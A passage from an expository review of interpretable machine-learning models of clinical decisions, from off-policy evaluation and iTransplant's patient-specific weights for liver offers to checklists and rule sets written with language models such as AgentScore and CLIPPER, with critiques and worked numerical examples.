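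These trees are readable, but they describe a model's errors, not the reasons for a decision. The records did not list the clinicians' actions, so the researchers inferred them from hourly changes in four quantities. Three of these are blood measurements, such as oxygen pressure, which can change without anyone adjusting the machine. Some apparent disagreements with clinicians may therefore only reflect changes in a child's condition.

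### From common practice to a recommendation

A description of what doctors do can also be used as advice. The simplest method Matsson and colleagues propose is to recommend the treatment that is most common for similar patients, according to the model. They see this as a way to standardise practice and draw on the experience of many clinicians.

The most common treatment is not always what most doctors would endorse. Suppose the patient in the last example had a 60% chance of switching drugs, and the likeliest new treatment had a 30% chance overall. Staying on the current drug would have a 40% chance, so the rule would recommend no change, although most doctors would have switched. With two separate trees, a reader can at least see this happen.

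Nobody has treated patients by this rule, so the researchers estimated its results from past patients whose treatment happened to match it. If doctors choose the recommended treatment 80% of the time at one visit and 50% at the next, a patient who received it at both visits gets a weight of 1 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5, and any other patient gets zero. The estimate is the weighted average of the outcomes.

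This works badly when few patients match, because a handful of them then dominate the average. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures the problem. For eleven patients, ten with weight 1 and one with weight 10, it is 20² / 110, or about 3.6.

For arthritis, the estimated disease activity score was 9.3 under the rule and 11.1 under current practice, where 10 is the boundary between low and moderate activity. The effective sample size was 406. For sepsis, the estimates correspond to survival of about 87% under the rule and 86% under current practice, but the effective sample size was only 64 and the results varied too much between splits to show an improvement.

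Reinforcement learning, which searches for the treatments with the best long-term results, produced rules that were much harder to evaluate. Their effective sample sizes were between 3 and 7 for arthritis and between 2 and 19 for sepsis. A rule that chose sepsis treatments at random had an estimated survival of about 99%, based on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. This result illustrates Matsson's argument in the thesis that a new policy can be evaluated from old records only if it stays close to current practice.

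Matsson and colleagues also tried recommending treatments by their outcomes. From the three most common treatments, they chose the one with the best average result among similar patients. The estimates for arthritis improved further, but the effective sample size fell to 17.

*An Interpretable AI Tool for SAVR vs TAVR* (2025) relies more heavily on outcomes. It concerns patients with a narrowed heart valve, which can be replaced by open surgery or through a catheter. The researchers estimated how each patient would have done with each treatment, then fitted a tree that divides patients into five groups and recommends one treatment for each. They gave extra weight to surgical patients who did badly and catheter patients who did well. This weighting seems likely to favour the catheter, and a doctor could not discover it by reading the finished tree.

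All these recommendations assume that the records include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. This is doubtful for arthritis, because doctors tend to continue a drug when it is working, and they may know it is working from information the registry leaves out.

Suppose a leaf contains 100 patients who look alike in the records. Eighty of them feel well, stay on their drug and have an average activity score of 8 at the next visit. The other 20 have told their doctor about worsening pain that nobody recorded. They switch drugs and average 18. Current practice gives an average of (80 × 8 + 20 × 18) / 100 = 10. The rule recommends staying on the drug, so its estimate uses only the 80 who stayed, and comes to 8. The rule appears to improve the average by two points, slightly more than the researchers found, but it would keep 20 people on a drug that isn't working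 for them.

The weights can't correct for this because they use only recorded facts, and no statistical test on the same records can rule it out. A readable tree is most useful here because a rheumatologist can look at the patients in one leaf, see that a fifth of them switched, and say what might have made those patients different, such as side effects or a planned pregnancy. The researchers can then check whether the registry recorded it.

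## Donor livers and antibiotics: weights that change with the patient

The points score for emergency admissions gave one point to every patient who lives alone. Doctors may give the same fact more weight for one patient than for another. A long journey on ice makes a donor liver a worse prospect for some patients than for others, and a fever may matter less once a patient is on antibiotics. Two groups of researchers have kept the weighted sum but used a neural network to set new weights for each patient or each day.

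When a donor organ becomes available, the allocation system offers it to a patient on the waiting list, and a clinician accepts or declines. Clinicians decline up to half of the offers to patients at the top of a list, and most of the Americans who die waiting had at least one offer declined on their behalf. *Closing the loop in medical decision support by understanding clinical decision-making* (Qin, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) studies what drives these decisions by fitting a model called iTransplant to 190,525 liver offers at ten American centres, which accepted about 9% of them.

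### One liver, two patients

Clinicians first name the match criteria, the factors that should count in judging a liver offer. Qin and colleagues used twenty. Most are facts about the donor, such as age, hepatitis, fat in the liver and whether the donor is local. A few depend on the patient, notably the MELD score, a standard measure of liver disease severity.

A neural network takes the patient's description, including diagnosis, blood tests and earlier surgery, and produces one weight for each criterion. The probability that the clinician accepts is then

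P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁m₁ + … + w₂₀m₂₀)),

where each m is the value of a criterion and each w is its weight for this patient. The network that sets the weights receives no facts about the donor, so a patient keeps the same weights for every liver.

In an invented case with four criteria, a liver could go to either Anna or Ben. Both have a MELD score of 15, but Ben also has liver cancer.

| Criterion | Value | Anna's weight | Ben's weight |
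|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's age, in decades above 40 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Regional donor, not local | 1 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Fat in the liver, in tens of per cent | 1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Patient's MELD score, in tens | 1.5 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **−1.8** | **+0.3** |
| **Probability of acceptance** | | **14%** | **57%** |

If the donor were local, Anna's probability would rise to 40%, while Ben's would rise only slightly, to 62%. A surgeon can see that distance is the main obstacle for Anna and hardly matters for Ben.

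The fitted model has a similar pattern. Qin and colleagues sorted one centre's patients into six groups. In one group, 62% of patients had liver cancer and a MELD score below 20, and regional donors counted less against an offer. They cite research showing that such patients tolerate livers that have spent longer on ice.

### Similar patients, similar weights

A flexible network could give two nearly identical patients very different weights, and nobody would trust the result. So Qin and colleagues added a penalty to the training, averaged over pairs of patients:

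(λ / 2) × ‖w₁ − w₂‖² / ‖z₁ − z₂‖².

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two patients' full sets of weights, and z₁ and z₂ are short numerical summaries of the patients, which the network also learns. Anna's and Ben's weights differ by 0, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the squares add up to 1.69. If the squared distance between their summaries is 4, the ratio is 0.42. If the squared distance is 0.25, the ratio is 6.76, so training pulls their weights together much more strongly.

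The network learns the summaries partly from the clinicians' decisions, so "similar" partly means "treated similarly". Two patients with similar records can still have very different summaries. Qin and colleagues want this flexibility because a small change in a patient's condition can sometimes justify a very different decision. But it means a doctor can't check the requirement against an ordinary idea of similarity.

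They also tested whether the weights point in the right direction. If a criterion has a positive weight, raising it slightly should raise the predicted probability. On 200 offers, the result depended on the strength of the penalty:

| Penalty strength, λ | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3% |
| 0.01 | 85.1% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% |

The version with the published accuracy figures used a penalty of 0.01, so it did worse on this test than a version with no penalty. It still did far better than LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a weighted sum to a black box's outputs around one case. LIME's weights for an ordinary neural network pointed the right way 46.8% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

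iTransplant passes automatically when the change is to the donor, because the weights stay fixed. All its failures come from changes to the patient, where its success rate must therefore be below 85%. Suppose Anna's MELD score rises from 15 to 20. At a weight of 0.8, its contribution should grow from 1.2 to 1.6. But the network also uses the new score to set the weights, and if it lowers this one to 0.5, the contribution shrinks to 1.0. Anna's chance falls from 14% to 12%, although the weight was positive throughout.

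The MELD weight can also mislead because the formula has no constant term. Suppose clinicians decline most livers for Anna because she is frail, and frailty is not one of the match criteria. Her MELD score is the same for every liver, so the network can reproduce these refusals by lowering her MELD weight. A reader would then wrongly conclude that the clinicians cared little about how ill she was.

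### What the changing weights add

Qin and colleagues compared iTransplant with readable models and black boxes:

| Model | AUROC for acceptance |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.775 |
| Logistic regression | 0.794 |
| Logistic regression, fitted separately to two groups of patients | 0.803 |
| Random forest | 0.852 |
| iTransplant | 0.895 |
| Neural network | 0.899 |

By these figures, iTransplant is about as accurate as a black box and much more accurate than an ordinary weighted sum. But the ordinary models used only the twenty criteria, which include little information about the patient beyond the MELD score. A neural network limited to the same criteria scored only 0.806. When the researchers added the patient's details to a weighted sum with fixed weights, it scored 0.875. That figure may be a copying error, since the same table lists identical figures for another method, but the text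 also describes a large improvement for the weighted sum. Most of iTransplant's advantage therefore seems to come from using the patient's details rather than from changing the weights.

The changing weights seem to help identify the rare acceptances. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when more of the offers a model ranks highest were accepted, was 0.502 for iTransplant and 0.439 for the fixed weights.

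iTransplant's probabilities look less reliable than its ranking of offers. Its average log-likelihood, a score that penalises misleading probabilities, was −0.396 (higher is better). Predicting each centre's overall acceptance rate for every offer would score about −0.32, assuming natural logarithms. A clinician should use "57%" to rank offers, not as a forecast.

### The same offer at two centres

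Qin and colleagues also fitted separate models to two centres, A and B, which each accepted about 11% of offers. They applied both models to offers that centre A had received. The two models' average predictions were almost equal, but their predictions for individual offers differed by 11 percentage points on average.

The researchers examined one offer for which the two centres' models gave very different predictions. A 38-year-old patient with a very high MELD score of 39 was offered a liver from a 53-year-old donor. Centre A accepted the offer. Its model put the probability of acceptance at 0.72, while centre B's model put it at 0.21. Two criteria accounted for much of the gap: the donor's age and a blood test for liver damage. When the researchers varied each one, they found that the probability of acceptance fell steadily with donor age in centre B's model but hardly changed in centre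 A's until the donor was past 30.

A medical director could take these curves to a meeting and ask whether the centre means to refuse such livers. But two networks trained on the same centre's records would also disagree about some patients, much as Gross and colleagues' networks did after copying one taxi driver. Qin and colleagues do not report the size of that disagreement, so we can't tell how much of the 11 points reflects a difference between the centres.

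When American clinicians decline a liver, they record a coded reason, such as the donor's age or the distance. Qin and colleagues used these codes to exclude refusals for reasons like "surgeon unavailable", but did not check the weights against them. If the weight on donor age were rarely high when clinicians gave donor age as their reason, either the weights or the stated reasons would be wrong.

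All six clinicians surveyed found weights specific to each patient more interpretable and more helpful than one set of weights for all patients. The four questions covered only preferences, so the survey doesn't show whether a clinician could explain why two patients' weights differed.

### A new rule for each day

iTransplant's weights depend on who the patient is. In Contextualized Policy Recovery, the method of Deuschel and colleagues, they depend on what has happened so far. A recurrent network processes all the earlier measurements and treatments, then produces a constant and a set of weights for today. A logistic formula applies these to today's measurements.

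The researchers used the model to predict antibiotic prescriptions for 4,195 patients in intensive care from seven measurements, such as temperature and white blood cell count. On the first day no patient has a history, so the weights are the same for everyone. In this invented example, the rules diverge on the second day. Creatinine is a substance in the blood that rises when the kidneys are working poorly.

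| | First day | Second day, after antibiotics | Second day, no antibiotics yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Temperature, per degree above 37 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Creatinine, per unit above normal | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 |

A patient has a temperature of 37.5 on the second day and creatinine two units above normal. If the patient has already had antibiotics, the sum is 1.5 + 0.1 − 1.8 = −0.2, which gives a 45% chance of another dose. With normal creatinine the chance would be 83%, so the doctor can see that the kidneys made the difference. Without earlier antibiotics, the same patient would have a 22% chance of starting them.

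In the fitted model too, the constant was positive after antibiotics and negative otherwise, and high creatinine counted against continuing them. Deuschel and colleagues suggest that once treatment has begun, doctors worry less about detecting an infection and more about side effects.

Other weights are harder to interpret. High potassium made doctors more likely to start antibiotics, and the researchers link this to infection rather indirectly, by pointing out that low *sodium* is a known sign of infection. A doctor can see from a readable weight that the model uses potassium, but still has to supply the medical reason, and can usually think of one.

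The method predicted both antibiotics and the brain scans in the Alzheimer's study better than earlier readable models did:

| Model | AUROC, antibiotics | AUROC, scans |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| INTERPOLE | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| POETREE | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Contextualized Policy Recovery | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Recurrent networks | 0.83–0.84 | 0.71–0.72 |

The figures for INTERPOLE and POETREE come from earlier papers, so they may not be strictly comparable. Plain logistic regression beat both on scans, so neither is a strong baseline there.

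For antibiotics, much of the improvement probably comes from knowing whether the patient received them the day before. When Deuschel and colleagues mapped the fitted rules, those for later days fell into two clusters. In one, 99.8% of the patients had received antibiotics the day before, and in the other, 99.3% had not. The researchers also grouped 2,938 patients by their first four days, and 71% belonged to groups that received antibiotics throughout or not at all. A rule that repeats the previous day's decision would be right for almost all of these patients after the first day, just as the previous drug alone predicted most arthritis prescriptions. They don't report how well that rule does, so we can't tell from the 0.82 how much the daily weights explain about starting or stopping treatment.

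For scans, the network was almost unnecessary. The researchers fitted a separate logistic regression to each combination of recent facts at each visit, and together these simple models scored 0.71. Because each visit had its own models, they could also have learned the study's scan schedule. Contextualized Policy Recovery did improve, to 0.763, when its network also received the patient's age and gender, which earlier models had not used.

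### The weights are readable, but the reason for them is not

Anna's table shows that a regional donor lowers the score by 1.4 points for her, but not why the same donor lowers it by only 0.2 for Ben. The difference comes from a neural network, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this black-box part is responsible for iTransplant's gain in accuracy.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, state the objection in general terms. If the weights can depend on the inputs in any way, the model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network. To prove this, let f(x) be the output of any black box and x₁ the patient's age. If age has a weight of f(x) / x₁ and every other input has a weight of zero, the weighted sum is exactly f(x). Every black box therefore has a perfectly accurate "explanation" in which only age matters.

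Their remedy is to penalise the network during training whenever a weight differs from the actual effect of a small change in the input on the output. iTransplant and Contextualized Policy Recovery use a different safeguard: they withhold information from the network that sets the weights. iTransplant's network receives nothing about the donor, so it can't adjust Anna's weights to suit a particular liver. The weighted sum therefore shows exactly how the prediction for Anna depends on the donor. Similarly, the antibiotic rule shows exactly how the prediction depends on today's measurements, given the patient's history.

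The objection leaves a serious gap in these models' explanations, though it doesn't defeat the models entirely. Ben's cancer changed the prediction without appearing in the table. iTransplant's network takes ethnicity as one of its inputs. If the network made distance count more heavily against patients from one ethnic group, each patient's table would still list only respectable medical criteria. A reviewer would have to compare the criteria's weights across many patients to notice.

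How much this matters depends on the model's purpose. Matsson and colleagues suggest that, to catch errors, a doctor using a model in practice may need to understand only its predictions for individual patients. A model meant to explain how doctors decide should ideally be understandable in full. Qin and colleagues aim to explain decisions, so by this standard iTransplant leaves out an important part of the explanation.

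*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) warns that giving a network a separate structure for contributions does not guarantee that they will be meaningful. A method that adds personal weights to a trained black box can have the same problem. In *Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models*, Khadem Charvadeh, Panageas and Chen (2026) studied 1,819 women starting hormone therapy for breast cancer. They trained a neural network to predict how each of two treatments would affect a liver enzyme, then fitted weighted sums to its outputs around each woman in the test set. The sums were faithful to the network, with an average error of 0.17 against 0.54 for LIME. But in the part of the sum that compares the treatments, creatinine had a positive weight for one woman and a negative weight for another, whose sum also gave large weights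 to race and marital status. A doctor can see these weights but cannot tell from the sums why the network produced them.

The personal rules also had little advantage in that study over a competing method that gave everyone the drug tamoxifen. The researchers estimated that the rules would lower the enzyme by 2.92 units on average, compared with 2.73 for the competing method.

One way to close the gap is to make the weights readable. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) traces networks of this kind back to varying-coefficient models, an older statistical method in which each weight depends on other facts. Such a model might set the weight for a regional donor at −1.4 + 1.2 × (1 if the patient has liver cancer, otherwise 0). That gives −1.4 for Anna and −0.2 for Ben, and a reader can see that the difference comes from Ben's cancer. The cancer adjustment is equivalent to a pair term,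 like the one for age and cancer in the pneumonia model.

*DeepCoDA* (2020) describes a partial version for other health data, in which a network sets each patient's weights. Plotting those weights against the inputs showed, for example, that one factor's importance depended on the value of another. A similar plot for iTransplant might show that cancer explains most of the variation in the weight on regional donors. Qin and colleagues added pair terms to logistic regression, which reached an AUROC of 0.824, but they paired the match criteria only with each other, so the model had no term combining cancer with distance.

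### Adding up the past

Deuschel and colleagues offer a different reply. In the ordinary version of their model, the network produces today's constant and gives no account of it. In a variant that they call globally interpretable, the constant is itself a sum over past days:

today's constant = α × (yesterday's weighted facts) + (1 − α) × (yesterday's constant).

The facts include measurements and treatments. α is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly facts count for less as they get older. If α is 0.5, yesterday's facts count for half their weighted value, those from the day before for a quarter, and so on.

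Suppose a patient is on the third day. Yesterday's antibiotics have a weighted value of 3.0, yesterday's temperature 0.4 and yesterday's creatinine −0.2, for a total of 3.2. The first day's facts add up to 1.2. If the constant started at zero, it is now 0.5 × 3.2 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 1.9. The doctor can see that 1.5 of this (0.5 × 3.0) comes from yesterday's antibiotics.

This variant loses little accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.80 for antibiotics and an unchanged 0.72 for scans. It addresses part of the objection because every past fact now appears in the sum with a stated amount.

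However, the amounts don't reliably show what would have changed the prediction. Without yesterday's antibiotics, the constant would be 1.5 lower, but the network also uses yesterday's treatment to set today's weights. Suppose that without the antibiotics, the weight on creatinine would have been −0.1 instead of −0.9. If the patient's creatinine is two units above normal, this change raises the total by 1.6. The total would then be 0.1 higher without yesterday's antibiotics, although the breakdown lists them as adding 1.5 points in favour of treatment today.

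The variant therefore explains the arithmetic but not the network's choice of weights. Researchers could test how much this matters by fixing every weight at its average across patients and measuring the accuracy again. If accuracy barely fell, a hospital could use the fixed weights and would have no hidden choices to explain. If it fell sharply, the choice of weights would be an important part of the decision, and the doctor would need an explanation of it.

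Deuschel and colleagues tested whether the method finds the right weights by simulating decision-makers whose weights depended on what had happened four steps earlier. The method recovered the true weights better than a post-hoc analysis of a recurrent network did, which supports building the weights into the model. But the simulated decision-makers used exactly the kind of rule that the method assumes, and real doctors may not.

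### Variables that clinicians chose

In iTransplant, clinicians choose the criteria before the network sets any weights. This could limit accuracy if the raw data contain useful patterns that clinicians have no name for. In *Learning Explainable Treatment Policies with Clinician-Informed Representations*, Ferstad, Fox and colleagues (2025) compared clinician-chosen criteria with learning from raw data, using data from 281 young people with type 1 diabetes in three trials of remote monitoring.

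The patients wore sensors that measured their glucose every five minutes. Clinicians looked at the readings regularly, often weekly, and sent some patients advice, such as a change of insulin dose. They didn't have time to review everyone, so the task was to choose the quarter of patients who would benefit most from a message, and the type of message to send. The measure of success was the change in time in range (the share of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL) from the week before to the following week.

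Two weeks of readings amount to 4,032 numbers per patient. The black-box versions used two standard algorithms to compress these into four or eight numbers without clinical names. The clinician-informed versions used familiar quantities such as average glucose, time in range and whether the patient had an insulin pump. Similarly, one version grouped the messages by numerical codes from a language model, and another used categories such as "advice about high glucose".

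Ferstad and colleagues divided the patients into three groups of roughly equal size, using one to fit the policies, one to choose the best policy and one to test it. The best policy used only the quantities that clinicians already saw on their screens, together with the clinical message categories. In the test group, its estimated benefit was 6.6 percentage points of time in range for the patients it selected (95% confidence interval 5.6 to 7.6), or about an hour and a half a day. Most of the black-box versions did no better than choosing patients at random.

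Readable variables also made the failure easier to diagnose. The best policy gave priority to patients with high average glucose, a recent fall in time in range or no insulin pump, as clinical guidance would suggest. The researchers plotted a black-box policy against the same quantities and found that it favoured patients with lower average glucose and more time in range, who needed help least.

An algorithm has little chance of finding good summaries of 4,032 numbers from only about 90 patients, and Ferstad and colleagues expect that more data might help the black-box versions. The result is therefore good evidence for using clinical knowledge when data are scarce, but weak evidence about large datasets.

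The benefit is also an estimate from past records, since nobody has used the policy to choose patients. Patients who have just had a bad week often improve without any message, so the researchers adjusted for what the clinicians could see when deciding whom to contact. The winning policy used largely the same information, so an imperfect adjustment may have favoured it. The estimated benefit fell slightly when the researchers adjusted for a longer history.

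The winning policy is less transparent than its variables. A language model sorted the messages into categories, and in one published example it labelled a message as advice to change insulin when the message only reported glucose levels. Automatically selected machine-learning models then estimated each patient's benefit, and these gave clinicians no weighted sum to check. The graphs can show a nurse that the policy generally favours the right kind of patient, but not why it put one child ahead of another.

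## Bedside checklists and rules written with language models

In the diabetes study, a language model sorted messages into categories that the final policy used. Three methods from 2026 go further and have a language model write the decision rules. The finished rules run without the language model, so a reader can follow the whole computation.

These methods all predict outcomes or labels, such as whether a patient will die in hospital or whether a text message is spam. They don't describe how clinicians decide, so the rules don't have to match anyone's reasoning, and Hoffman's warning about paramorphic models doesn't apply. The important questions are whether people can use the rules and whether the rules would still hold once people acted on them.

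### One point per rule

Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, present AgentScore, which builds short medical checklists in five steps:

1. A language model proposes yes-or-no rules. It sees the names of the measurements and summary statistics, but no individual records. A rule can use a threshold, a range, a ratio, a change over time, or a short combination with "and" or "or".
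2. A program calculates the AUROC of each rule on its own and rejects any rule below 0.60. It also rejects most rules that pick out nearly the same patients as an earlier one.
3. A language model reviews the surviving rules and discards any that make no clinical sense. At this step it can't add or change rules.
4. A language model chooses up to six rules, each worth one point, and revises its choice several times. The program keeps the combination that predicts best for patients held back from training.
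5. The program sets the number of points that counts as high risk. It maximises sensitivity (the share of patients with the outcome whom the checklist flags) plus specificity (the share of other patients whom it doesn't flag).

The 0.60 test is stricter than it looks. For a yes-or-no rule,

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of patients with the outcome who meet the rule − share of other patients who meet it) / 2.

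A score of 0.60 therefore requires a gap of 20 percentage points. Suppose a rare complication is always fatal and occurs in 5% of the patients who die. A rule that checks for it scores only 0.525, so the program rejects the rule. Rejecting such rules suits a checklist of six items, but a doctor shouldn't assume that something left off the list is harmless.

One of the published checklists predicts death within three years for people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. It measures lung function by FEV₁, the amount of air a person can blow out in one second, as a percentage of the amount expected for someone like them. Here it is beside an invented score with unequal points:

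| Item | Checklist | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| FEV₁ down at least 15% from its five-year best | +1 | +3 |
| FEV₁ at most 50% | +1 | +2 |
| FEV₁ at most 30% | +1 | +5 |
| Intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 at home | +1 | +2 |
| Normal body weight | not used | −3 |
| **High risk from** | **2 points** | **4 points** |

An invented patient has an FEV₁ of 44%, down from a best of 62%, and spent 12 days in hospital on intravenous antibiotics. She gets one point for the decline and one for an FEV₁ below 50%, so the checklist classes her as high risk. If her best had been 50%, the decline would have been too small to count and she would have scored one point.

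If her best had been 56%, the answer would depend on how the doctor reads the first rule. A fall from 56% to 44% is 12 percentage points, or 21% of the earlier value, and the published wording, though very short, could refer to either measure.

Very poor lung function effectively counts for two points, although each item on the checklist is worth one. Anyone with an FEV₁ of 30% or less is also below 50%, so they get both points and are classed as high risk regardless of the other items.

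### Readable but not usable

The invented score resembles those from FasterRisk, a 2022 program that Rudin helped to design. FasterRisk searches for a short sum of whole-number points, which can be unequal or negative. If the patient's weight is normal, her total is 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 and she isn't at high risk, but if she is underweight, her total is 5 and she is at high risk. Unequal points let one sign count for more than another, and negative points let a reassuring sign lower the total.

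Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues argue that a readable model can still fail at the bedside, because a tired doctor who is interrupted may get the arithmetic wrong. A decision tree requires the doctor to keep track of a branch, and an additive model requires looking up values on curves, while a checklist only requires counting. They point out that many established scores already work by counting. CURB-65, for example, gives pneumonia patients one point each for confusion, high urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and age, and recommends hospital treatment at three or more points. They also cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who showed in 1979 that sums with equal weights often predict about as well as sums with the best weights.

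The argument is weaker where a computer already holds the patient's data. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues accept unequal points if software adds them up, but some of their own rules seem to need software too. Their checklist for heart failure gives a point if bicarbonate divided by chloride is below 0.2. A patient with values of 20 and 102 gets the point, and one with 21 and 102 doesn't. Most people would find that harder to work out in their heads than 3 + 2 − 3. The researchers say a laboratory system can calculate such ratios in advance, but the same system could add up a FasterRisk score.

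### Eight predictions

The researchers tested AgentScore on American hospital records. Two tasks were to predict death in hospital among patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) or heart failure. Four were to predict a long stay, and the others were to predict kidney injury and the start of drugs that raise blood pressure. The last task is closest to a clinician's decision, but predicting that a clinician will start the drugs doesn't show whether they should.

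| Model | Average AUROC, eight tasks | Death with atrial fibrillation | Pneumonia stay over 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| AgentScore | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| FasterRisk | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Optimal Checklists | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Optimal Checklists also gives one point per rule, but it chooses from a fixed list of conditions instead of having a language model invent them.

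On average, a checklist of at most six items scores only 0.01 to 0.02 below logistic regression and a decision tree. The researchers didn't test an additive model, which might have scored higher than either. Some of AgentScore's accuracy may also be less useful than it seems. Doctors diagnose kidney injury largely from a rise in creatinine, and one published checklist for predicting the injury gives a point for high creatinine. Part of that checklist's score of 0.79 may therefore come from detecting injuries that had already begun.

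The comparison with FasterRisk is less fair than it looks in the table. To make the models similar, the researchers allowed FasterRisk only the weights −1, 0 and +1, which removed its main advantage over a checklist. The rules that the language model invented explain little of the gap, since FasterRisk's average rose only from 0.68 to 0.69 when it selected from the rules AgentScore had collected.

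The statistical tests mattered more. A language model that wrote checklists without them averaged 0.59.

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also fitted checklists to data from British patients with cystic fibrosis and tested them on data from Canadian patients. The checklists predicted deaths better than the usual guidelines for lung transplant referral, but their AUROC was only about 0.60, so a doctor should not rely heavily on the result for any one patient.

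### What 18 clinicians chose

The researchers then asked 18 clinicians from six countries, 16 of whom had at least six years' experience, to compare AgentScore's checklists with scores from FasterRisk. The clinicians saw one pair for each of four problems: death in intensive care, sepsis, respiratory failure and cardiac events. The labels did not show which method had produced which score, and the researchers told the clinicians to assume that both predicted equally well.

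| Question | Chose AgentScore | Chose FasterRisk |
|---|---|---|
| Which better matches the reasoning in clinical guidelines? | 85% | 15% |
| Which would be easier to apply at the bedside under time pressure? | 71% | 29% |
| If both had passed external validation, which would you rather deploy? | 81% | 19% |

Asked which style they preferred overall, 12 chose AgentScore, one chose FasterRisk and five chose neither.

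The preference is clear, but the percentages come from 72 answers by 18 clinicians. The published significance tests treat all the answers as independent, although each clinician's four answers are not. Only a third of the clinicians gave the same answer about ease of use for all four problems, so the advantage in ease of use seems to depend on the particular scores.

The answers to the general questions don't fully support the case for counting. On a scale from 1 to 5, the clinicians rated their willingness to use a one-point checklist at 4.33 and their willingness to use a score that needs mental arithmetic at 3.89. They rated the importance of being able to memorise a score at 3.22, not significantly above neutral. They may have preferred AgentScore partly for its content, since they praised rules that combine measurements in familiar ways, such as heart rate divided by blood pressure.

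In their comments, clinicians complained about FasterRisk points such as +3 and +5, so FasterRisk seems to have had unequal points in the survey but not in the accuracy test. Neither comparison shows how much accuracy those points add, which a hospital choosing between the methods would want to know. Nobody timed the clinicians or checked their totals. A simple experiment would give them real cases and count the mistakes.

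### One rule per round

*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a method that isn't specific to medicine. In each round, a coding model (a language model that writes programs) receives up to 100 labelled examples and writes one rule as a short program. Another program scores the rule on all the training data and keeps or discards it. It then reweights the examples so that the next round concentrates on those the rules don't yet explain.

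In one published run, the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The first rule picked out married people aged 30 or over with a degree who work at least 40 hours a week. High earners who met the rule made up p = 0.141 of the total weight, and other people who met it made up q = 0.016. The rule's strength is

α = ½ ln((p + ε) / (q + ε)) ≈ 1.04,

where ε is a small correction, here 0.002, that prevents division by zero. The program multiplies the weights of the high earners who met the rule by e^−1.04, or 0.35, because the rule has explained them. It multiplies those of the others who met it by e^1.04, or 2.83, because the rule got them wrong. The two groups now weigh about the same (0.050 and 0.045), so repeating the rule would gain almost nothing. Everyone else's weight grows by about 7% when the program rescales the total to 1.

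To classify a new person, the program adds up the strengths of all the rules that person meets, plus a constant, and predicts a high income if the total is positive. This is another weighted sum with decimals. By the standard of Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, it would be readable but not usable at the bedside.

SLIPPER is the natural comparison. It is an older method that uses the same rounds and weights, but builds each rule by trying out conditions and measuring how well they fit. When both methods were limited to 100 examples per round, CLIPPER made fewer errors at every size of training set. With 1,200 training examples, its error rate was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for SLIPPER. But SLIPPER normally searches all the data. In the next table it does so, and the coding model can check how much weight a draft rule covers in the full training set. The errors are averages over seven datasets,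 on subjects such as income, reoffending and stroke.

| Training examples | CLIPPER | Ordinary rule search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8% | 26.2% |
| 250 | 23.2% | 23.9% |
| 600 | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.4% | 22.0% |
| 2,000 | 22.2% | 21.3% |

So the language model helps most when data are scarce. Another version combined the two methods by also giving the language model the best single condition for each factor, as found by the ordinary search. This version beat SLIPPER at every data size except the largest, where its error was 21.6% and SLIPPER's was 21.3%.

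The advantage was much larger for text. With 750 training examples, CLIPPER misclassified 14.8% of messages and reviews, and SLIPPER 26.0%.

The rule sets were typically short, with medians of 4.5 to 13.5 rules across the versions and training sizes that Kumar and colleagues list. But with 2,000 training examples, the version with the most help produced from 1 to 74 rules, and a rule can contain several conditions. Someone who needs a short model would have to set a limit, as AgentScore does.

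### Taking the names away

Kumar and colleagues thought that CLIPPER did well because the coding model uses general knowledge about the world, which may include the fact that education tends to raise income. To test this, they replaced every meaningful name with an arbitrary identifier, so that "age" might become "a01" and "married" might become "v1". They left the numbers and the training examples unchanged.

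With 250 training examples, CLIPPER's average error on eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8% when the names were removed. SLIPPER, which uses ordinary search and can't make use of names, had an error of 23.1% on the same datasets. This suggests that CLIPPER's advantage here came from the information in the names.

The effect varied widely by task. Removing the names raised the error by 3.3 points for judging whether water is safe to drink and by 2.5 points for predicting reoffending, but hardly changed it for loan repayment. For predicting who goes to college, the error fell by 2.2 points, from 19.0% to 16.8%. This last result is very uncertain, but one explanation is that the names led the coding model to write rules that sounded right but fitted these students badly.

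The test doesn't separate general knowledge from memory of the datasets, because removing the names would make both harder to use. Most of these datasets are well known, and the coding model's training data may have included text about them. Kumar and colleagues checked this for text, using labels published after the coding model's training ended, and CLIPPER still did better than SLIPPER (6.9% against 8.4%). They didn't run a similar check for tables.

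### Plausible rules that are wrong

Background knowledge helps a language model propose sensible rules, and testing them on data can then remove those that don't predict well. In the income example, the coding model later proposed a rule that selects married managers who work at least 40 hours a week. Among the people who met this rule, high earners outweighed the others by about 2.5 to 1, but the program rejected it because adjusting the constant was more useful at that point. The test therefore measures how much a rule adds to the model so far, rather than whether the rule is true.

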